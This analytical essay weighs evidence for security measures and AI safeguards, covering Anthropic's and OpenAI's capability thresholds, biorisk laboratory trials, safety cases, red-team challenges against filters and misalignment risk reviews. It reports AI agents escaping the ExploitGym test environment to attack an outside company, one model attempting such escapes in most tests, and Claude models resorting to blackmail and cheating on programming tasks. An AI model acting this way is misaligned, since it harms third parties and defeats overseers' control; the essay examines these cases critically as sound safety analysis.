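An unfalsifiable claim puts the whole burden of proof on the sceptics. Putting it all on the measure's supporters would be equally unfair, since they can't prove that an attack is coming. But either side can give an estimate, and it makes sense to ask the supporters first because they want other people to pay. They should state the measure's cost, the loss from a successful attack, the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and the frequency of attack at which it breaks even. Sceptics then have something specific to dispute. If the measure is cheap and the loss would be irreversible, the sceptics should have to explain why the true frequency is below the break-even figure.

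Officials don't always accept even this modest burden. The Government Accountability Office asked the Department of Homeland Security for a full cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States. According to Mueller and Stewart, the study would have taken a few analysts about a year at most. The department agreed that the study would be helpful but said it would place "significant burdens on agency resources".

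A British bill known as Martyn's Law shows how a measure can pass review without evidence that it works. It would require premises that hold 200 people or more to prepare for terrorist attacks. The Home Office's impact assessment, *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill* (2024), put the cost at £1.8 billion over ten years for 178,900 premises. The only benefit it could put a figure on was £20 million from a reduction in ordinary crime. It estimated the direct cost of the five attacks of 2017 at £196 million. Even if the law prevented all such harm, the direct savings would cover its cost only if attacks on the scale of 2017 would otherwise happen roughly once a year. Including indirect costs could change that result considerably.

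The RPC reviewed the assessment in *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill* (2024) and found no evidence that the bill would reduce terrorism at small venues. It also warned that attackers might move to less protected places, such as streets. It rated the cost-benefit analysis "weak" but the assessment as a whole "fit for purpose", because the overall rating covers only the estimated cost to business and the treatment of small firms.

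### Running costs and reversibility

A measure that costs $1 million once and lasts ten years costs $100,000 a year, ignoring interest. If it would prevent half of a $100 million loss, it breaks even when the yearly risk of that loss is 0.2%, compared with 2% for a measure that costs $1 million every year. We can therefore be more willing to adopt one-off measures, such as verifying a program, than password rules, which require effort from users every day.

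Deciding whether to keep a measure also differs from deciding whether to buy it, because nobody can recover money already spent. A bank should compare only the future running costs with the losses it expects the measure to prevent. A steel door may be worth keeping even if buying it was a mistake, but a guard who should never have been hired costs another salary every year.

How easily the bank can reverse a measure also matters. A bank can try an extra login check for a year and then switch it off, so it can start with weak evidence. A measure that requires a new building or a new agency should have more evidence behind it from the start. The decision is hardest when the measure is expensive to undo and the loss it is meant to prevent would be permanent, because the bank may be stuck with a mistake whether it acts or waits.

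### Deciding in advance when to stop

An organisation that adopts a measure on the basis of an estimate can write down at the time what would change that estimate. Suppose our bank buys the $1 million measure because it thinks the yearly risk of an attack is above 2%. It could agree to check after five years whether any of fifty similar banks without the measure had been attacked. If none had, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the yearly risk at 1.2% (3 divided by 250 bank-years), which is below the 2% used to justify the purchase. The bank could also require testers to confirm that the measure stops about half of attacks. Setting these conditions beforehand prevents the measure's supporters from explaining away the result.

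An expiry date returns the burden of proof to a measure's supporters, because the measure lapses unless somebody makes the case for keeping it. A measure that is only due for review continues unless somebody makes the case against it. Expiry suits measures that have high running costs and guard against repairable losses. Where a single lapse in protection could be disastrous, a compulsory review is safer because the measure stays in force even if the committee is late.

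The Home Office set a review of Martyn's Law for April 2030, and the RPC praised the department's plan for evaluating the law. But counting attacks will give little evidence by then of whether the law prevents them. The Home Office lists seven attacks since January 2017 on public venues of the kind the law might cover, or about one a year. By the standard used earlier for trials, detecting that the law had halved this rate would take about fifty years of records before the law and another fifty after it. The 2030 review will have to test something else, such as whether staff in an unannounced drill can evacuate a building or lock the doors against an attacker.

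## AI threat levels set by what cannot be ruled out

Several AI developers have written down what would make them start using stronger safeguards, much as the bank that bought the $1 million measure could write down in advance what would make it stop paying. A safeguard is a security measure for an AI model, such as a filter on its answers or protection of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The developers name a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and test new models against it.

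Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first policy of this kind in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a basic set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), for every model. It required a stricter set, ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and then use them.

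Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold, so a policy needs a default. By default, Anthropic acted as though the model had crossed it. The company could keep a model under ASL-2 only if it could make a case that the model's abilities fell well short of the threshold. Under this *rule-out standard*, a developer applies safeguards unless it can show that the dangerous ability is absent, whereas under a rule-in standard it would apply them only after showing that the ability was present.

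Evidence of absence is hard to get, for the reasons Herley gives. Anthropic had to argue that it had overlooked no serious route to harm, but nobody can observe that a list of attacks is complete. It also had to show that its researchers couldn't get dangerous help from a version of the model without safety training, but even if they failed, somebody more skilled might still succeed. The company made the task manageable by narrowing the claim: it considered only attackers with realistic resources, assumed no surprising advances in technique, and planned to test again once six months of improvements had accumulated.

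### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not determined that the model required them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below the ASL-3 threshold for ASL-2 safeguards to be sufficient. Opus 4 did clearly better on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3 and applied it as a precaution. It had already planned to do so for its next leading model, partly because it expected the first version of the safeguards to need improvement and wanted to start early.

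The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. They sometimes block legitimate questions, and they need extra computing power, though Anthropic described the amount as moderate. To protect the weights, Anthropic limited how much data could leave its network and required two people to authorise certain actions.

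Anthropic said that it lacked the evidence to call Opus 4's classifiers unnecessary. It did not claim that they were necessary, or that the model would lead to a catastrophe without them. Further testing could change the evidence, so Anthropic said that it might turn the measures off if it later determined that the model was below the threshold.

### What the written tests could show

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined how eight developers tested for biological risk. They found no published information on whether four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had run such tests. Among the others, sets of automatically marked questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Leading models already had near-perfect scores on most of the public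 sets. The hardest set was about problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best models had overtaken them.

Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such a test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that we start with a 10% chance that a model can significantly help a novice. A model with that ability passes the test 95% of the time. A model without it passes 80% of the time, because it can answer the questions but can't get a beginner through the practical work. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to 2.7%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 11.7%. A developer can therefore take reassurance from such tests while its models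 fail them, but has little reason for alarm from the results once the models pass.

The developers' private tests were harder to judge because the developers published few details about them. In one trial, Anthropic's threshold for "significant additional risk" was five times the average score of people with only the internet. That average was 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether the scale went above 100%. If 100% was the maximum, no result could have reached the threshold.

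Ho and Berg also thought that the tests left the strongest sceptics' objection unresolved. These sceptics say that making a biological weapon takes manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory, neither of which a written test measures. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to develop such weapons, but that Anthropic had been largely justified in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are compatible under a rule-out standard, which requires safeguards when there is no strong evidence either way.

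Anthropic had gone somewhat beyond question-and-answer tests. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts marked the plans. People who could use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than people with only the internet. In 2024 Anthropic had also run a pilot with eight people in a real laboratory. Access to the model made no measurable difference, but participants did surprisingly well with or without it. Anthropic took this as a hint that manual skill might be less of a barrier than sceptics thought, though it noted that the tasks were fairly basic.

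### A trial in a real laboratory

Anthropic then helped to pay for a much larger laboratory trial, very probably the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

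For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for the laboratory work of making a virus. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials to use. The judges didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet-only group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most useful source.

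Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. It suggests that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold benefit from those AI models, but it can't exclude a doubling. By the earlier formula for comparing two groups, reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 350 people per group.

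By the time the results appeared, Anthropic had released two more generations of its largest model, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. This delay matters more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. If the trial had found that the mid-2025 models helped novices a great deal, we could expect their successors to do the same, since they are generally more capable. A finding that the models helped only a little applies only to those models. So when a developer releases a new model every few months, a slow trial can show that the current model is dangerous but can rarely show that it is safe.

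Ho and Berg had suggested repeating such trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, which would shorten the delay but not remove it. The control group's results should stay useful for longer, since they don't depend on any AI model. About one novice in fifteen completed the central tasks with only the internet, so manual skill is a serious but not absolute barrier.

### What Anthropic loosened

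On 24 February 2026, six days after the date on the trial report, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its policy. It said its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the biological risk from a given model was low. Those tests weren't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and said laboratory research had not resolved it, especially because stronger models arrived before the studies ended.

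Anthropic had previously promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, whatever other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the strongest safeguards for future models, such as security that could resist most well-funded states, are now recommendations. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. The new policy also no longer lists the specific controls that future models would need, and asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is contained.

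Anthropic gave three reasons. Its own uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments and rivals to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the top level of security for model weights "currently not possible". It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

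This only partly fits Herley's ratchet. As he would predict, Anthropic is keeping the safeguards already in use. In May 2025 it had said that it might turn ASL-3 off, but under its new policy it promises to keep protections that are equally strong or stronger, and to extend them to more uses if models become able to help with new kinds of weapon. Anthropic has a good reason for this, since its models have become more capable, but nobody ever established whether Opus 4 had needed the safeguards.

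Anthropic withdrew its promises about future safeguards, so they did not act as a ratchet. It had no evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary, and it still recommends that the industry adopt them. It dropped the promises because of the burden the safeguards would impose, much as happened with the rule about removing shoes at airports. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

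Two smaller changes are better evidence that a developer can relax a requirement by reasoning about the threat. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that the level of ability to copy itself and operate independently that it had first considered for a model would no longer require ASL-3. In May 2025 it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. The weapons threat involved many people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from an employee stealing the weights. Both decisions rest on an account of how the harm would happen, as the case against forced password changes did. The second also made ASL-3 easier to meet in the month Anthropic first applied it, so an outsider might reasonably want the reasoning checked independently.

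### When the danger has to be shown

A rule-in standard has the opposite weakness, because the developer must show that a model has crossed a threshold, and weak tests will tend to produce the verdict "not crossed". In the made-up example, a model that passed the test had an 11.7% chance of being dangerous. Two developers could agree completely about this evidence and still make different decisions. A developer that requires safeguards unless the chance is below 1% would apply them, while one that waits until it is above 50% would not.

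This bias is greatest where a threshold covers a long process. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses CB-2, the higher biological and chemical threshold for new kinds of weapon, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists that the whole process would otherwise require. One stage at which the model falls short is enough to show that it has not crossed the threshold. Showing that it has would take evidence about every stage, and nobody could ethically run the complete experiment.

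Anthropic has so far judged that its models fall below CB-2, but with decreasing confidence. It treated Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed only the lower threshold, the ability to help with known weapons, and said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and released the related model Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as before. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that verdict, knew of no automated test for CB-2 newer than one from May 2026. The bias may have mattered little here because Anthropic kept strong safeguards anyway, but it would matter more if the safeguards depended on the verdict.

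The same difficulty affects thresholds for AI that does AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which it would have had to do in some form if the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle a doubtful verdict, at least where the extra safeguard takes as little effort as a report.

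OpenAI has mostly followed the rule-out approach. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer, as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, its own definition of High. It made the same decision for GPT-5. One person involved said publicly that releasing the agent without High-level safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", Fortune (2025) reported. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers.

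A year later, OpenAI applied the standard to computer security. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them, all without human help. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

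OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence the company had by 1 September. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In other assessments, it broke out of a protected browser and took full control of an operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold and confirmed the classification in its *Safety overview* (2026) when it released the model two days later.

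Evidence confirmed the concern behind the precaution in less than four weeks. This is possible in computer security because testers can quickly attack a copy of a real system without hurting anyone. Biology has no equivalent test. One confirmed case also doesn't show that "cannot rule out" is usually a good guide to danger. Developers could find out by recording how often they later learn that a model had crossed the threshold, how often they learn that it had not, and how often they never learn. They have not yet learned the answer for Opus 4.

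### Who sets the threshold

Some critics object to the thresholds themselves. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare them with the limits that engineers set for nuclear plants and other dangerous systems. Those limits are numerical, so a protective system might have to work at least 999 of every 1,000 times it is needed. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the everyday risks that people accept. He thought experts should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to tolerate.

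Khlaaf and West say that AI developers do both jobs, and that developers use words such as "catastrophe" without defining them or saying what probability would be acceptable. They also argue that outsiders can't verify claims about what AI models can do, because companies and armed forces keep the details secret and general tests reveal little about any particular use. They are mainly concerned with military AI. They fear that unproven claims of great ability, combined with talk of an arms race, will lead governments to adopt unreliable systems.

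They are right about the missing numbers. "Significantly help" could mean raising a novice's chance of success by a tenth or multiplying it by ten. If Anthropic had set the threshold at a fivefold increase, the laboratory trial would have been good evidence that the models of mid-2025 were below it, but a twofold threshold would have left the question open. A number for the acceptable probability of a catastrophe would be harder to use. Engineers can test a safety valve thousands of times and count the failures, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks.

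Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Until that happens, the company that wants to release a model also judges whether the danger has been ruled out.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, go further and apply Popper's complaint to the belief that advanced AI will kill everyone. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present training methods give AI systems strange, unintended preferences, and that a system more powerful than humanity would kill everyone as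 a side effect of pursuing such preferences.

Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, since they agree that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a system's motives when its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that someone could raise the same doubt about a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, but that is implausible without specific evidence.

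Yudkowsky and Soares have a point about the friendly behaviour. If training produces it whatever the underlying motives, then by the law of likelihood it hardly favours either view, just as a bank learns little from a quiet decade if its measure would have stopped every attack. But that means they can't count it in their favour either. The cookies are a poor comparison. Suspecting a colleague who brings food to work seems absurd because we know from long experience that almost no such colleagues are poisoners, and we have no such base rate for superintelligent AI.

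One reader of the essay replied that many arguments about AI risk must be logical rather than empirical, because the behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. He added that when researchers do produce it in weaker systems, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. But Yudkowsky and Soares had offered six examples, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on programming tasks. They saw signs of alien motives, whereas Barnett and colleagues saw ordinary human failings. Neither side had said beforehand what would count as alien, so each could fit the examples to its own view. Herley's repair would help here too. The two sides could agree on an experiment and say what each expects to see before anyone runs it.

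The book's title is also an open-ended prediction. Someone could build a superintelligence and live with it peacefully for ten years, and a believer could still say that it hadn't killed everyone *yet*. A deadline would make the claim falsifiable, but testing it would require building a superintelligence, which its supporters expect to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues prefer to make AI safe by releasing it, watching for problems and fixing them, as people did with cars and aircraft. One serious failure would refute the claim that this approach is sufficient, but if the failure were irreversible, the refutation would come too late to help.

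"Unfalsifiable" is too strong a word for many other claims about AI risk. The claim that AI models help novices in a laboratory was merely untested until researchers ran the experiment. Whether a particular model could guide someone through an entire biological attack also has a definite answer, although the full test would be a crime. By contrast, no observation could refute the claim that somebody will eventually cause a catastrophe with an unguarded model. People also use the word for claims that only insiders can check. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of that product's safeguards, describes any claim by OpenAI to have met its own security standard as "basically unfalsifiable from the outside", though an auditor with access to the company's systems could test it.

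### Confirmed threats and withheld evidence

Some warnings about AI have come true. One was that an AI agent would someday leave a test environment and attack a stranger's computers. This prediction had no date, and a single event confirmed it in 2026, when agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its systems.

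The incident also refuted the claim that the test environment was sufficient to contain the agents, but it didn't show which additional safeguards are necessary. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for its public products would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI then based an experiment on the incident, giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment with tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. So the incident confirmed a vague warning and also gave researchers a precise claim to test. The incident doesn't settle the argument about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because Barnett and colleagues had already accepted that AI systems will exploit loopholes in the tasks they are given.

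Other warnings depend on evidence that the public can't see. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't check the work. The claim is still falsifiable, because any competent cryptographer who had the methods could test them.

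The news site The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. This is much better evidence than the companies' word alone, although the public doesn't know how much of the mathematics the agency saw. The companies also now plan to adopt newer cryptographic standards themselves by the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned, which they would have little reason to do if they doubted the result.

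The public has less evidence for judging a developer's claim that it can't rule out a biological danger. Anthropic does not publish details of the threats it considers most serious, so as not to encourage anyone to attempt them. Its 2026 policy requires outside experts to review a nearly complete version of its risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out a great deal. In February 2026 Anthropic said its models did not yet require such a review, though it was running trials of the process.

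Anthropic and OpenAI could withhold their cryptographic findings for now but publish a hash of them, a short scrambled code that reveals nothing about the contents. Once the weak algorithms were out of use, the companies could release the findings, and anyone could check that they matched the hash. This would work only if the weaknesses did not extend to the hash function.

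## Evidence that AI safeguards prevent harm

Until about May 2025, AI developers said their models were safe because the models lacked dangerous abilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all accepted that their most capable models might help someone make a biological weapon, as Stein-Perlman (2025) pointed out in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. They now relied on safeguards to keep the risk low, so their safety claims needed evidence that the safeguards worked.

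Saying that a safeguard "works" can mean that it resists attempts to get around it, that it prevents harm that would otherwise have happened, or that nothing else could have prevented that harm. These meanings correspond to the sufficiency, improvement and necessity claims about passwords. Evidence for one may not be evidence for the others. For example, an empty vault that no burglar can open resists attack perfectly but prevents no thefts.

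### What developers test

Most published tests measure how well safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get past an early version of the company's filters and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Anthropic also ran about 10,000 automated attacks on the filters it was preparing to release, and the filters blocked 99.7% of them.

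These results are good evidence that the filters are hard to get around. Anthropic noted, however, that the filters it released might be easier to beat, because they were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to raise fewer false alarms. The results also don't show how many attacks there would have been without the filters. Anthropic accepted this, writing that nobody could quantify the risk from solid real-world statistics. It therefore aimed to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and it can test those obstacles without knowing how many people would take those paths.

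Anthropic made one numerical prediction, that a publicly known method for getting detailed answers to most dangerous questions would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Anyone who recorded when such methods were available could check this, but the prediction is about how well the safeguards resist attack, not how much harm they prevent.

When testers find no way through a safeguard, their result resembles a bank's ten years without a theft. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each of several models for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the research group FAR.AI. For models that resisted every attack, they reported a minimum cost of finding a reliable attack but no maximum. By the rule of three, 1,000 failures are compatible with up to 0.3% of such attacks succeeding, so an attacker who chose at random would need at least about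 330 attempts on average. The true average could be 330 or a million, or there may be no such attack.

Even the minimum applies only to attackers who search the way the testers did. On one model that failed the test, about 6% of the random attacks worked reliably in at least one dangerous field, compared with 77% of the attacks that experts assembled. Timm and colleagues therefore say that meeting their standard doesn't guarantee that a model is secure.

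### From test results to an estimate of risk

To turn a measure of how well safeguards resist attack into an estimate of harm, a developer has to estimate what attackers would do with the model's extra help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how an imaginary developer might do this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here the developer wants to show that its model, with safeguards, adds less than a stated amount of expected harm each year. It is concerned about novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

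The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to know. A red team, whose members are paid to attack the developer's system, then tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how many answers each member gets and how long it takes. Bans would interrupt the test, so the system only tells members when it would have banned them and adds the delay a ban would have caused to their recorded time. The developer uses these records to estimate E(r), the time a novice would need to spend evading the safeguards to get r requests answered.

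The yearly risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that a novice who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to spend. The integral is simply the average chance of success. The developer calculates R once for a world without the model and once for a world with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the risk that the model adds.

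Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If a novice makes Q requests a week to an unguarded model, r requests take him r/Q weeks. With safeguards, the same progress takes longer:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The table gives an invented example in which every novice is willing to spend twenty weeks. A novice who spends ten of those weeks getting around the safeguards gets only as far as he would have in ten weeks without them.

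| Input | Invented value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 5 | Experts' judgement |
| Damage from a successful attempt | $1 billion | Experts' judgement |
| Time a novice will spend | 20 weeks | Experts' judgement |
| Chance of success in 20 weeks without AI | 1% | Experts' judgement |
| Chance of success with the unguarded model | 2% in 10 weeks, 5% in 20 | Experts' judgement, informed by tests of the model |
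| Time spent evading safeguards | 10 of the 20 weeks | Red team's results, extrapolated |

Without AI, the expected damage is 5 × $1 billion × 1%, or $50 million a year. The unguarded model adds $200 million a year, for a total of $250 million, and the guarded model adds $50 million, for a total of $100 million. If the developer's limit on added damage is $75 million a year, it can release the model only with its safeguards.

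Suppose there are ten attempts a year instead of five. The guarded model then adds $100 million, and the safeguards are inadequate. If there is only one attempt a year, the unguarded model adds $40 million, and the developer could have met its limit without safeguards. The red team's results are the same in every case, so whether the safeguards are inadequate, adequate or unneeded depends here on the number of attempts, which nobody has measured.

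Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and suggest handling the uncertainty by making cautious choices. But cautious estimates multiply, so if the experts double their estimates of the number of attempts, the chances of success and the damage, the estimated risk is eight times as high. A safeguard can then look essential even though nobody's best guess supports that conclusion. Clymer and colleagues recognise this danger and warn against "crying wolf".

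The formula can also err in the other direction. If evasion took 19 of the 20 weeks, the guarded model might appear to make the world safer than no model would, because the formula assumes that the novice keeps trying to get past the safeguards. A sensible novice would give up and use the internet, so a developer should treat a negative added risk as zero.

Several findings would overturn the developer's conclusion, such as the red team discovering a much quicker way past the safeguards or the experts having overlooked another route to harm. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the tests to continue after release. In one of their simulations, a trick that defeats every safeguard becomes available, and the risk takes three months to pass the limit because novices need a long time to carry out an attack. A developer that always responds within a month would be in time, but it would be too late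 if an attack took only a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

All of these findings would be reasons to strengthen the safeguards. The calculation could also support removing them if it showed that the unguarded model added less than the limit, but Clymer and colleagues assume that tests have already shown the unguarded model to be dangerous. A developer that applied safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, can't assume that. The developer could run the calculation with the safeguards switched off and publish the number of attempts at which they become necessary, much as in a break-even analysis.

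### Models that can't yet do the harm

Developers also guard against the models themselves by monitoring them and isolating them from other systems, in case a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with that rating as a best guess. They wrote the review for METR, which evaluates AI models. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light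 and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

If a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, it won't cause one whether its safeguards are perfect or worthless. A year without a catastrophe is then no evidence about whether the safeguards work. It is also poor evidence about the next model, which may be capable enough to test them for the first time.

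That test may come soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

An absence of incidents is stronger evidence that a safeguard works when models have already shown that they can do the harm. Agents broke out of the ExploitGym test environment in 2026. If equally capable agents took similar tests for a year and none escaped, that would be some evidence that the new barriers worked, provided that Anthropic or OpenAI would have noticed an escape.

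### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's August report also disclosed an accidental gap in its safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the filters against biological weapons didn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewed suspicious messages at the time.

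Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from deliberate safety testing, leaving 62 others.

This is the closest published evidence to an outcome test of the filters, but it shows little about whether they were needed. Even if none of the 62 conversations was a real attempt to make a weapon, the rule of three would allow a rate of up to six people making such attempts per 100,000 contractors. Among 100 million users, that would mean up to 6,000 people. The contractors also weren't typical users, because outside companies had hired and vetted them, though Anthropic said many of those companies' checks couldn't have stopped even the less capable attackers it worries about. Because few people could have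 known the filters were off, the gap doesn't show how many would seek out an unfiltered model if they knew where to find one.

The gap shows that a good test result means little if the safeguard isn't running. In August 2025, while these filters were off, Stein-Perlman wrote that some companies' protections seemed adequate if enabled, but that it was unclear whether they were always enabled. Anyone who took those eleven months as proof that Anthropic's filters worked would have been partly crediting filters that were switched off.

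### Open-weight models as a comparison group

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and disable its safeguards. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, behind the developer's filters. Users of open-weight models therefore seem to be a control group without safeguards. A researcher could compare the harm they do with the harm done by users of hosted models, without withholding protection from anyone.

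Suppose an open-weight model is as capable as the first models that developers guarded with biological filters. If people used it for several years and nobody carried out an attack with its help, that would be some evidence that the filters had not been needed at that level of capability. If attackers repeatedly used open-weight models but never hosted ones, the filters would look useful.

Open-weight models have usually been less capable than the best hosted ones, so if their users do less harm, it may be because the models give worse advice. A researcher could match each open-weight model with an older hosted model of similar ability, but people may have used the two in different years, when other conditions also differed.

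Attackers who meet good safeguards on one model could also look for another, as Timm and colleagues warn. Suppose ten would-be attackers prefer a hosted model and ten others prefer an open-weight one. If the hosted model gets a filter and all ten of its attackers switch, a comparison will find no attackers on the hosted model and twenty on the open one. The filter will look perfect, although all twenty still have unfiltered help. A filter protects the public only from attackers who give up or who get worse help from the model they switch to.

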